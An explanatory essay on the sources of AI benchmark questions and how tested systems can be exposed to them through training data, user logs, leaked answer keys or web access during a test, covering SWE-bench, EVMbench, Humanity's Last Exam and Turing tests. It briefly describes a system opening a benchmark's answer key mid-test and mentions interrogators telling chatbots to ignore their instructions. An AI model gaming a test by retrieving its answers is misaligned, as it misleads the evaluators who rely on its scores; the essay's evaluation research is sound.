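# Where AI test questions come from, and whether the tested system could have learned them

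## What a test question is, who handles it, and what contamination means

In the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), a test question is a single input given to an AI system to judge its output. It can be an exam question, a request to repair a piece of software, or the opening message of a conversation. Researchers also call it an item, a query or a prompt. Most test questions come with a reference answer, which is either a stored solution or a hidden check, such as a program that tests the repaired software. A benchmark is a set of test questions, either fixed or periodically renewed, with a rule for scoring the answers. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the fixed kind as a triple, D = (X, Y, S), where X is the set of inputs, Y the expected outputs, and S the function that scores an output against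 Y. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school math word problems, X is the set of problems, Y the correct numbers, and S a check for an exact match.

Most tested systems are large language models, which produce text one fragment (a "token") at a time. The provider is the company that trains the tested system or runs it for others. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection, much of it scraped from the web. In post-training, the provider adjusts the model on smaller collections, which contain either worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or tasks for which the model generates answers and is rewarded for the good ones (reinforcement learning). Test questions can enter the training data at either stage, and outsiders often cannot check because many providers keep that data secret.

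### The jobs behind the word "source"

Suppose a chemist writes this question: "25.0 mL of an acetic acid solution takes 18.6 mL of 0.100 M sodium hydroxide to neutralise. What is the concentration of the acid?" The reference answer is 0.0744 M (0.100 × 18.6 ÷ 25.0). The chemist is the author, the person or AI system that composes the question. A question composed by an AI system is a synthetic question. A university group gathers 400 chemistry questions, including this one, and keeps 150, so the group is the selector. A testing institute stores the 150 questions and decides who may see them, so it is the holder. The questions form a private test set as long as the institute does not publish them.

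A proctor gives the system the questions and oversees the conditions, such as how many attempts it gets and whether it can reach the internet. The proctor usually sends each question through the provider's own programming interface, so the text ends up on the provider's computers. A grader, which can be a script, a person or another AI model, then compares the output with the reference answer, 0.0744 M. In a small project, one team may do nearly all of this. On some public platforms, the people who judge the answers, called raters, also ask the questions.

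Readers can easily credit or blame a question's author for effects that the selector caused. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, imagine two equally able systems, each of which solves half of the tasks in some field. If a selector keeps only the tasks that the first system solves and the second fails, the first will score 100% and the second zero, a meaningless gap however well each question was written. The paper makes a related complaint about Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard expert questions. It says the organisers chose five models and kept only questions that all five failed, which penalises those five and favours any new model.

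A test set is less likely to leak if its holder keeps it private, but Wohnig and colleagues object that outsiders then depend on one curator for access, updates and scoring. They also argue that AI testing mostly lacks the proctors, identity checks and appeals of a human entrance exam. A team can train on the test set, submit as often as it likes and report only its best results.

### Where the tested system could meet the question

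The tested system may have learned the answer to the chemist's question from the source the chemist used to write it. Suppose the volumes come from an online laboratory manual that works the same titration through to the answer. A model trained on the manual can then recall 0.0744 without calculating anything, even if nobody outside the institute ever saw the test question. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this derivative contamination, and their example is a private genomics benchmark built from published case reports. They count exposure as a direct leak if keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented it, and as derivative if not. This criterion suits the manual, but it works less well for a question copied word for word from a public exam, because secrecy would not have prevented the exposure even though the question itself is in the training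 text. Questions about the future raise a related problem. If the chemist had asked which of two untried catalysts would perform better, and a journal published the result before the provider collected its training text, the model could recall the result instead of predicting it.

Test questions can spread more widely once the institute posts its file online, because web crawlers can collect it and people can copy it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on a search engine for exact phrases in web-scale text, describes several ways that benchmark entries came to match text online. Other benchmarks and online quizzes had reused GSM8K problems, and blogs and papers had quoted examples from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Some entries came from the internet in the first place, as with AIME, an American mathematics competition, while some in the multiple-choice benchmark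 MMLU matched online text only by coincidence. For a large majority of the affected entries, the web text included both the question and its answer. Some benchmarks publish their questions but withhold the answers, which removes the easiest form of recall, though a paraphrased answer elsewhere on the web could still inflate a score.

The question can also leak when people enter it into a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)*, a textbook on post-training, notes that users type benchmark questions into models and that the text can end up among the candidate training data for later ones. This is indirect leaking, in which a provider keeps what people type into its system and may later train on it. The chemist might paste the titration into a chatbot to see whether it is hard enough. The selector might run all 400 questions through several models to discard the easy ones.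 The proctor must send the question to run the test, so even a private test set is not wholly private after its first use. The reference answer can stay private unless a user reveals it by correcting the model. Whether the leaked text reaches a later model's training data depends on how long the provider keeps it and how the provider uses it.

People can also carry test questions to the provider. The chemist may be a contractor who writes test questions for the institute and training examples for the provider, or a member of the selecting group may later take a job at the provider. Either could pass on a question without handing over a file, for example by writing a training example based on a half-remembered titration with the same numbers. There is little evidence for this route. Wohnig and colleagues list collusion between benchmark creators and model creators among the risks, but they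 mean tailoring test suites to favour a model, and they don't report an actual case.

The last opportunity for contamination comes during the test. A proctor might leave the answer file in a folder that the tested system can read. In software tests, the project's stored history sometimes contains the repair the question asks for. A system with web access might search for the titration and find the published benchmark, answers included. Angulo and colleagues call such contamination acquired, and they stress that it belongs to a single run. A question that is safe with the network off can be compromised in a later run with it on, so the author and the holder cannot vouch for it in advance. Whoever runs the test has to cut off the network, clear the working folders and read the record of what the system did. Angulo and colleagues do not accept telling the system not to look for answers as a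 safeguard, because the test's integrity would then depend on the system obeying.

### Exposure, contamination and validity

Exposure, the broad term, means that the tested system, or the people or data used to train it, had access to a test question or its answer by any of the routes above. Contamination, in the narrow sense, means that test questions or answers entered the system's training, so that its score may reflect recall. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no unified definition of contamination in the field and sorts cases by whether they arise in pre-training, in fine-tuning or after deployment. Angulo and colleagues use the word for everything from copied source material to answers found mid-test. Under that wide definition, they conclude that a private test set prevents only one of five types of contamination. This conclusion depends on how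 they define the types and does not measure how often each occurs, but it is a fair warning against treating secrecy as a complete remedy.

The word "may" in the narrow definition matters because contamination does not inflate a score by a fixed amount. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) took clean versions of small open models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) and gave them 25 billion more tokens of pre-training. In the first 2 billion tokens they planted five copies of test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of programming exercises. Scores jumped above those of matching clean models, but the advantage shrank as training went on, in some cases to almost nothing by the end. The effect of post-training on clean data depended on the method. Larger models showed more memorisation after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning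 they turned the leaked material into more general ability. These models are tiny by commercial standards and the questions were planted early, so the result does not justify ignoring leaks. It does show that finding a question in the training data does not establish how much of a score is due to the leak.

Training on questions similar to those in a test is different from training on the test itself, just as a student who has practised a hundred titrations has not seen the exam. Such practice doesn't weaken a claim that a system can do titration arithmetic, but it does undermine a claim that the system can reason about unfamiliar chemistry. The line between practice and contamination is blurred, however. Chen and colleagues count a question as contaminated if the training data contain a version with altered punctuation, swapped synonyms or an added opening line, though they acknowledge that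 others dispute this. There is good reason to side with them. Angulo and colleagues recount that in 2023, training on reworded test questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an odder sign of contamination. When models had trained on mathematics problems with the same words as the benchmark but different numbers, their benchmark scores could rise even if the trainers gave rewards at random.

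One practical check for the chemist's question is to change the volumes, reword the sentence and see whether the system still gets it right. Angulo and colleagues ask testers to choose such changes before scoring and to report results for both the original and altered versions. A large drop on the altered versions is evidence, though not proof, that the system relied on a familiar pattern.

If a system finds the answer online during the test, that exposure can spoil the score as thoroughly as contamination in the narrow sense, in which the answer enters training. Whether a lookup is a problem again depends on what the score is claimed to show. If the claim is about research skill with web access, looking up the properties of acetic acid is legitimate, but opening the benchmark's answer key is not.

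All of this affects validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes the leap from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to "has strong reasoning ability". Reasoning ability is a construct, a general attribute that nobody can observe directly, so testers estimate it through questions that depend on it. Two questions therefore apply to every source of test questions: whether the source makes the score mean what people claim it means, and whether the tested system could have learned the question or its answer.

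A source of test questions can be free of contamination and still be a poor measure of ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, which candidates take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how a system handles larger numbers, even if the AIME paper were new and no system had seen it. Published documents seldom settle whether a system was exposed to the questions. Angulo and colleagues had outside coders review 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 5% fully reported a control against direct leaks, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The sample was small, and the coders often disagreed about when the risk of a system finding answers during the test applied. Researchers can also look for exposure afterwards, for example by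 searching training text or comparing scores on altered questions.

### How benchmarks obtain their questions

*Measuring what Matters* also has the most useful count of where questions come from. Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 benchmark articles that met their criteria. Reviewers could tick several sources for one benchmark. The coded data, which the team posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, show options for real tasks (such as bug reports from software projects), questions crafted by the benchmark's authors, crowd-sourced questions, modified versions of another benchmark, questions generated from a template, and questions generated by a language model. The main totals are these:

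| Where the questions came from | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's authors wrote them by hand | 43.3% |
| An existing benchmark | 42.6% |
| Human exams and other pre-existing sources | 38.2% |
| A language model generated them | 31.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because benchmarks commonly combine sources, and only 33.6% relied on a single one. Among those, the most common source was another benchmark, which supplied all the questions for 7.7% of the 445. RAGTruth, a benchmark for detecting made-up statements in a model's output, is marked as using five sources (real tasks, crowd workers, an older benchmark, templates and a language model). In a benchmark like that, the risk of exposure can differ from one question to the next. Convenience also plays a part, as 12.3% of the benchmarks drew exclusively on readily available datasets.

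These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and the question sources they ticked overlapped by only 54% on average (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.56, where 1 is perfect). The paper is also slightly inconsistent. In one passage the 38.2% covers exams and other pre-existing sources, and in a later one it covers previous benchmarks and exams together, which cannot be right if existing benchmarks alone account for 42.6%. The paper also reports that 47.5% of benchmarks generate synthetic examples to increase their size, well above the 31.2% for language models. Template-made questions might explain the gap, but Bean and colleagues do not say so. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024, so it cannot show how much AI systems have written since.

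Even with those reservations, reuse is clearly common, and Bean and colleagues warn that reused material is more likely to have appeared in pre-training data. Their categories describe where the text began, but not which channel it later passed through or who saw it on the way. The "LLM-generated" category also covers both questions written by an unrelated model and questions written by the tested system itself. The second case introduces self-bias, the advantage a system gains on a test that it wrote or graded compared with tests made by others.

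## Questions written by people: experts, paid annotators and borrowed material

A commissioned question is written for the test, whether for pay, a prize or a share of the credit, as when a chemist writes a titration problem. A borrowed question began as something else, such as a school exam, a bug report or a security audit, before a benchmark team reused it. The difference affects both what a score means and what the tested system could have learned. Borrowed material existed before the benchmark and outside the team's control, so it may already have been in the system's training data. A commissioned question is new, but its author knows it is for a test, and the author's habits and pay can influence how it is written.

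### Borrowed questions in the training data

SWE-bench, a widely used programming test from 2023, borrows its questions from problem reports, called issues, in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing program code. Each issue came with the fix that the project's developers had written. The tested system receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own. Automatic tests, hidden from the system, then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. The issue, the developers' fix and usually the tests had already been public for some time on GitHub, where many providers collect training data.

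To find out how much such material a model had already seen, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, compared 83 software benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, an open model from 2023. They chose StarCoder because anyone can inspect what it trained on. A program searched some 1.7 trillion pairs of benchmark entries and training files for overlapping text and flagged about 6,700. Two annotators then read each flagged pair and judged whether the two texts were copies, or did the same thing under changed names. They confirmed 1,950 pairs as duplicates. On average, 4.8% of the questions in a Python benchmark had leaked, against 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. The differences between individual benchmarks were much larger:

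| Benchmark | Questions found in StarCoder's training data | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs (repairing classic algorithms) | 100% | The training data included a copy of the benchmark |
| BigCloneBench (recognising duplicated code) | 55.7% | The benchmark and the training data drew on the same project |
| BugsInPy (repairing Python programs) | 11.0% | Six of the benchmark's source projects were in the training data |
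| SWE-bench Verified (a checked subset of SWE-bench) | 10.6% | Both used GitHub issues |
| CodeEditorBench, one Java portion | 9.9% | Both used problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding |

Benchmarks with commissioned questions had less leakage. The rate was 1.8% for HumanEval, whose makers wrote its 164 problems by hand, and 0.4% for MBPP, whose exercises came largely from crowd workers. StarCoder's training code came from GitHub repositories collected between 2015 and 2022, so the 8.7% of SWE-bench questions found in it were there before SWE-bench existed.

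The averages need caution because they depend heavily on QuixBugs, which has only 40 questions but accounts for more than half of the Python average. Zhou and colleagues call leakage a significant challenge for program-repair benchmarks and report an average of 12.5%, but the average is about 1.5% for the eight benchmarks other than QuixBugs. For APPS, a collection of coding problems, they list 108 leaked questions out of 10,000 but give the rate as 10.8% instead of about 1.1%. These figures are weak evidence about current models, whose training data are newer and mostly secret.

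They also used APPS to measure how leakage affects scores. The 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems at the first attempt and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of 4.9. At most 108 problems had leaked, so 4.4% means five solved problems or fewer. The leaked problems may also have been easier, since APPS mixes three levels of difficulty and the comparison does not separate them. Leakage plausibly raises scores, but this ratio is too uncertain to apply to other benchmarks.

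*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of whether recent models could recall tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. In the audit, GPT-5 received each task with its official repair and had up to 15 turns to elicit details from another model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all recalled some details. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini produced details of the task text and the repair when given only a task's identification number.

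An interrogator that has the answers can give them away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published selected examples but didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered. The audit therefore shows that models from three companies had seen some of the material, but not how much of their scores came from it. In one example, GPT-5.2 was repairing Django, a toolkit for building websites, and the hidden tests required an option that the question never mentioned. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. This is part of Django's public history, so an experienced Django programmer might also know it, and the model could have learned it without seeing SWE-bench.

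Security audits raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of whether AI systems can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The test contains 117 flaws (120 according to later analyses) from 40 past audits. Most of the flaws came from public contests in which auditors compete to find them. The system has no internet access during the test. OpenAI reported that its best system exploited 71% of the flaws in the exploitation part.

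In March 2026 the auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that cutting off a model's internet access doesn't remove what it learned in training. Most of the contests date from 2024 and 2025, and the training data of the leading models ran to May 2025 (Claude Opus 4.6) or August 2025 (GPT-5.2), so the firm concluded that the models had probably been trained on the audit reports. It inferred this from the dates and did not test what any model had memorized. OpenZeppelin is also developing its own AI security tools. It then examined the newest audits, which the models were least likely to have memorized, and judged four of the listed flaws invalid. One of them supposedly lets an attacker collect two refunds by cancelling the same order twice, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address, so the program refuses the second. OpenZeppelin blames the uneven quality of public security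 data, but all four errors come from audits of a single blockchain, Tempo, and OpenAI had added those audits to the contest material.

A direct way to test for recall is to use flaws that came to light after training. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts from after mid-February 2026, by which time nearly all the models they tested had been released. None of the five AI agents in the exploitation test completed an attack in 110 attempts. Contamination may not account for the whole fall from about 70% to zero, because the new test was also stricter, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. It required agents to read the state of a copied live blockchain, prepare their own tokens and finish with a profit. In detection, the best agent found 65% of the new flaws, against 47.5% for the best agent on the original set, though each new case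 had only one flaw to find. A cleaner experiment would use the same task for flaws from before and after training.

School and university exams also circulate widely. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found exam questions online more often than questions written by crowd workers or AI models, frequently on flashcard and tutoring sites. In MMLU, which draws on student exams, they found 45% of the sampled questions online, and ten models averaged 85% on those and 75% on the rest. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, however, the models did slightly worse on the questions found online. The search results matched those of human checkers only 71% of the time, and the search missed many questions that people could find.

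### Questions that were never meant to be questions

Borrowed text can also be a bad fit for a test. In the same audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had engineers examine the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair need not have. For example, one set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the question, so a system that fixes the bug without using that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the question did not describe. In one case, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics program, had fixed three issues in one change, but the question describes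 only one of them.

These faults increase the advantage of having trained on the problem. A system trained on the original repair can reproduce the function's name, which an equally able system without that training would have to guess. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to pass such tests if the problem had appeared in their training data.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of software projects, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgment found 200 faulty tasks among the 731 public ones, and a panel of engineers found 249. The reason for these faults applies to borrowed material in general. Developers write issues and tests for colleagues who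 already know the project and can ask what was meant, and a test written to check one particular change is a poor way to judge other valid solutions. OpenAI now asks for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test AI systems.

### Do human exams measure the same thing in AI systems?

A human exam could be free of errors, and new to the tested system, and still mislead. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should stop drawing conclusions about human traits from AI scores on human tests. They start from the way psychologists build a test for a construct, or trait, such as extraversion or mathematical ability. The psychologists write questions whose answers should vary with the trait and try them on a sample of people. In the simplest model, the score on question i is

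Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, αᵢ is a baseline for the question, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. The psychologists estimate α and λ from human answers and keep the questions that work.

The next step is a condition called measurement invariance. A test may compare members of a group g with everyone else only if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

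This means that among test-takers with the same level of the trait, group membership does not affect the distribution of answers. The sample did not include AI systems, and we cannot assume that λ is the same for them. A law student who can recall hundreds of rules has usually also learned to apply them, so an exam that tests recall can provide some evidence of legal skill. A language model may recall the rules without being able to apply them. Sühr and colleagues conclude that without a check for invariance, a model's score on a human test does not measure the human trait. Their clearest evidence concerns personality questionnaires. Many of these word half of their items in reverse, so a model that gives the same reply to every item can score near the human average.

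The best-known reply is that benchmarks can rank systems without measuring a trait. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, accuracies changed but the order of the models stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that this makes benchmarks useful for comparing models, but they argue that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. This rules out comparing a model with a person, and often comparing models from different companies.

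Their argument is strong against a claim such as "this system has the legal ability of a top graduate". It is much weaker against the statement that a system answered 90% of the questions in a chemistry exam correctly, provided that the system had not seen them before. It also applies less to SWE-bench than to an exam whose questions stand in for some wider ability, because SWE-bench tests software repair, which is what people want to know about.

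### Commissioned questions and the habits of their authors

The classic example of question writers leaving traces is SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that Stanford researchers released in 2015. Crowd workers were given the caption of a photograph and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The tested system had to say which of these relations held between the caption and a new sentence. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given only the new sentence. With no caption to compare it to, the classifier should have done no better than guessing, which gives about 34%, but it got 67% right.

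The workers' shortcuts explain the result. The quickest way to write a false sentence about a man playing a guitar is to write that nobody is playing, or that the man is asleep. For a true sentence, a worker can safely replace the guitar with "an instrument", and for one that might be true, add a motive or a detail that the caption leaves out. A system trained on thousands of such sentences learns that "nobody" goes with "false", so its score overstates how well it reasons about the caption and the sentence. This isn't contamination, since the system has seen none of the test questions. The score is inflated because the same people, paid by the piece, wrote both the training examples and the test.

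Researchers have since used similar checks on multiple-choice tests by hiding the question and showing a model only the answers. Balepur and colleagues found that high scores on this check can exaggerate how much models rely on shortcuts. They asked three strong models to choose an answer and then guess the missing question. If the guess matched the real question, they did not count the success as a shortcut, since the model had worked out what was being asked. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that its researchers wrote themselves, the share of suspicious questions fell from 83% to 6%. Memorisation could explain some of that fall, because a model that had memorised TruthfulQA could also supply the missing question. The same study found 47% of the benchmark online.

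Balepur and colleagues checked each benchmark question against 19 rules that educators use, such as having a single correct answer and avoiding vague wording. Questions from student exams broke far fewer rules than those from crowd workers or automatic methods. Across all the benchmarks, models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the badly written questions moved some models by up to two places in a ranking of ten, whereas removing the questions found online left the order unchanged. AI judges decided which questions broke the rules, and they agreed only moderately with human judges, but the results suggest that a benchmark team worried about leaks should worry at least as much about editing its questions.

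### Expert questions and their errors

Benchmark makers turned to experts partly because models had come to do well on the questions crowd workers could write. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held or were working towards doctorates. A second expert answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it with free use of the web. Writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly, which discourages questions that are merely obscure or confused, and when the outsiders answered incorrectly, which discourages questions that anyone could look up.

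Experts in the right field answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for the outsiders, who spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The gap between experts and outsiders shows that the questions require specialised knowledge. The 65% is harder to interpret, because an expert who disagrees with the reference answer may have slipped or found a mistake in it. Rein and colleagues put expert accuracy at 74% after discounting slips that the experts later recognised. They also published a smaller "Diamond" set of 198 questions, with stricter requirements for agreement between the experts.

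Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025, was a much larger effort. Nearly 1,000 contributors supplied its 2,500 questions, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes. Contributors first had to submit each question to several leading AI models, and it went to human reviewers only if the models failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts reached that stage. The prizes therefore rewarded questions on which the models were marked wrong, which can happen because a question is hard or because its reference answer is wrong.

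This procedure concentrates errors. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong reference answers. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. They are marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer does not match the reference. The reviewers therefore receive 240 questions, and the share with wrong reference answers has risen from 5% to 21%. Unless the reviewers work through each solution in full, they will miss many of these errors.

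Later audits found errors on about that scale. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research, and estimated that 29% had answers that the literature contradicts. The exam's organisers commissioned their own review of those subjects and arrived at about 18%. The gap reflects how often specialists disagree over what counts as wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a review of the whole exam by a separate team, passed only about a quarter of the questions without changes, revised more than 1,100 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revised questions needed clearer wording or a better explanation, so not all of the remaining three quarters had wrong answers.

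Even specialists who write unpublished questions for a well-funded project make many mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of original research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. If all these errors had made the reference answers wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. Some errors may have been less serious, but small differences between high scores on the old version are still not very reliable. Few outsiders can report mistakes when the problems are private.

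### Keeping the questions that a model fails

Screening questions against AI models affects fairness as well as accuracy. Suppose systems A and B each solve 50 of 100 questions, and whether B solves a question has nothing to do with whether A does. Someone who wants a hard test keeps only the 50 questions that A failed. A now scores 0%, while B still scores about 50% because the selection ignored its results. The two systems are equally able, so the whole gap comes from the selection.

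Real systems tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the gap smaller. If B solves only 10 of the 50 questions that A failed, B scores 20%, and the test still makes A look worse. A may also score above zero on a second run, because a model's answers vary between runs.

Wohnig and colleagues make this objection to Humanity's Last Exam. They describe it as a test that every chosen model failed, which is slightly too strict, because the organisers accepted a multiple-choice question even if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Even so, the score gap between the screening models and a later model reflects both real progress and the way the questions were selected.

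Screening makes good practical sense because a test on which every system scores 95% cannot show which is better, and expert reviewers are too expensive to spend on questions that any model can answer. The bias also matters less once the screening models go out of use, because nobody then needs a fair score for them. Comparing two newer models avoids the most direct form of the problem but does not remove it entirely, because a newer model may share training data, and therefore blind spots, with a screening model from the same company.

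Researchers studied this trade-off before the present generation of models. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI laboratory launched in 2020, asked people to write questions that fooled a current model while other people checked that the questions were sound. Wohnig and colleagues credit it with exploring this kind of collection, but say that its central organisation and the effort of annotation limited its reach. To measure how such selection affects scores, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered existing test sets with 18 different models in turn. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, as intended, but the ranking of the tested models could change with the choice of filter. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. In smaller experiments on two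 sets that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score fell more than the others'.

These experiments used language models from before 2022, so the effects may be larger or smaller with newer models. But the mechanism does not depend on how new the model is, and the errors in Humanity's Last Exam fit the finding about disputed questions. People selecting questions can reduce the damage by screening with several unrelated models, keeping a random sample of the questions those models solved, and leaving the screening models out of the published ranking.

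### The annotator who drafts with a chatbot

The line between human and machine authors is less clear than most documentation implies. Suppose an institute pays an annotator for each new chemistry question. The annotator asks a chatbot for ten titration problems, picks one, changes the volumes and submits it. The institute will record the question as human-written, but it is synthetic, because the chatbot composed it and the annotator only selected and edited it. If the annotator had devised the problem and used the chatbot only to correct the grammar, the question would be human-written. In mixed cases, it makes sense to classify a question mainly by who supplied the problem and its solution, rather than who worded it, because the problem and solution determine what the question tests.

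Drafting the question with a chatbot makes its label inaccurate and could also leak the question indirectly before the institute receives it. The problem may come from a textbook that other models were also trained on. If the institute later tests the same chatbot, self-bias could affect the score without the institute knowing.

How often this happens is uncertain. The best-known estimate comes from Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records to see who had pasted text, and a classifier trained to recognise chatbot-written summaries, they estimated that workers had used a chatbot for between 33% and 46% of the summaries. The sample was tiny, and summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot. In a larger follow-up,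 published in a journal in 2025, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the rate at about 30%. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to copy and paste roughly halved the rate.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found a similar level when they asked participants directly. About 34% of their participants on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit people for studies, said they had used an AI model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The true share may be higher, since some users would not have admitted it. None of these figures covers people who write test questions, or behaviour in 2026. Experts who write for a prize may be prouder of their own ideas than workers paid small sums to summarise abstracts, but they also have far better chatbots than those workers had in 2023.

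Drafting with a chatbot need not make a question worse. The experts who wrote SuperGPQA, a large benchmark of graduate-level questions, openly worked with language models. Balepur and colleagues found that it had the fewest writing flaws of the benchmarks they checked that did not come from student exams. If an institute asks its annotators which chatbot they used, and for which part of the question, it can at least leave those questions out when it tests that chatbot.

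## Questions asked live by raters, users and proctors

Questions that experts and annotators write in advance are stored and can leak before the test. In live questioning, a person writes the question during the test, so there is no file to leak. This protects a single question put to a single system quite well, but it works less well on a platform where the public asks millions of questions, because people repeat questions and the systems' providers receive all of them.

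### Who composes the question

If the chemist types a titration problem to an unseen partner to find out whether it is a person or a machine, she is an interrogator, the questioner in a Turing test. If she types it into a website where she compares replies from two unnamed systems and picks the better one, she is a rater. If she asks a chatbot because she needs the concentration of a flask on her bench, she is an ordinary user, and no test is taking place. Her message becomes a test question only if someone later takes it from the chatbot's logs and puts it to another system, and by then it is a stored question like any other.

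Proctors supervise a test but don't write its questions. For the SAT, the American college entrance exam, the College Board keeps the questions confidential and proctors monitor the testing conditions. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that this arrangement protects human exams better than AI tests, because candidates remember only some of the questions, while an AI provider can log them all. Whether a system could have learned the questions in a proctored AI exam would therefore still depend on who wrote them and where they had appeared before.

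### What interrogators choose to ask

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to tell them apart. In the version researchers now usually run, one player is a person and the other is a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a move in a chess endgame. He thought questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and he let the interrogator choose what to ask.

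That freedom makes the test hard to prepare for, but it also makes the result depend on what interrogators think to ask. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a recruitment site. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human. Some of the language models received only brief instructions, while others also had to play a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human; guessing would give 50%.

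| Machine | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

Interrogators rarely asked the kind of question that Turing had in mind, testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk about the other party's day or job in 61%, and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Questions about the weather or human experiences tended to work worst for identifying the machine, which makes sense because the systems were trained on a lot of human writing about both. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a stock trick for exposing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its instructions.

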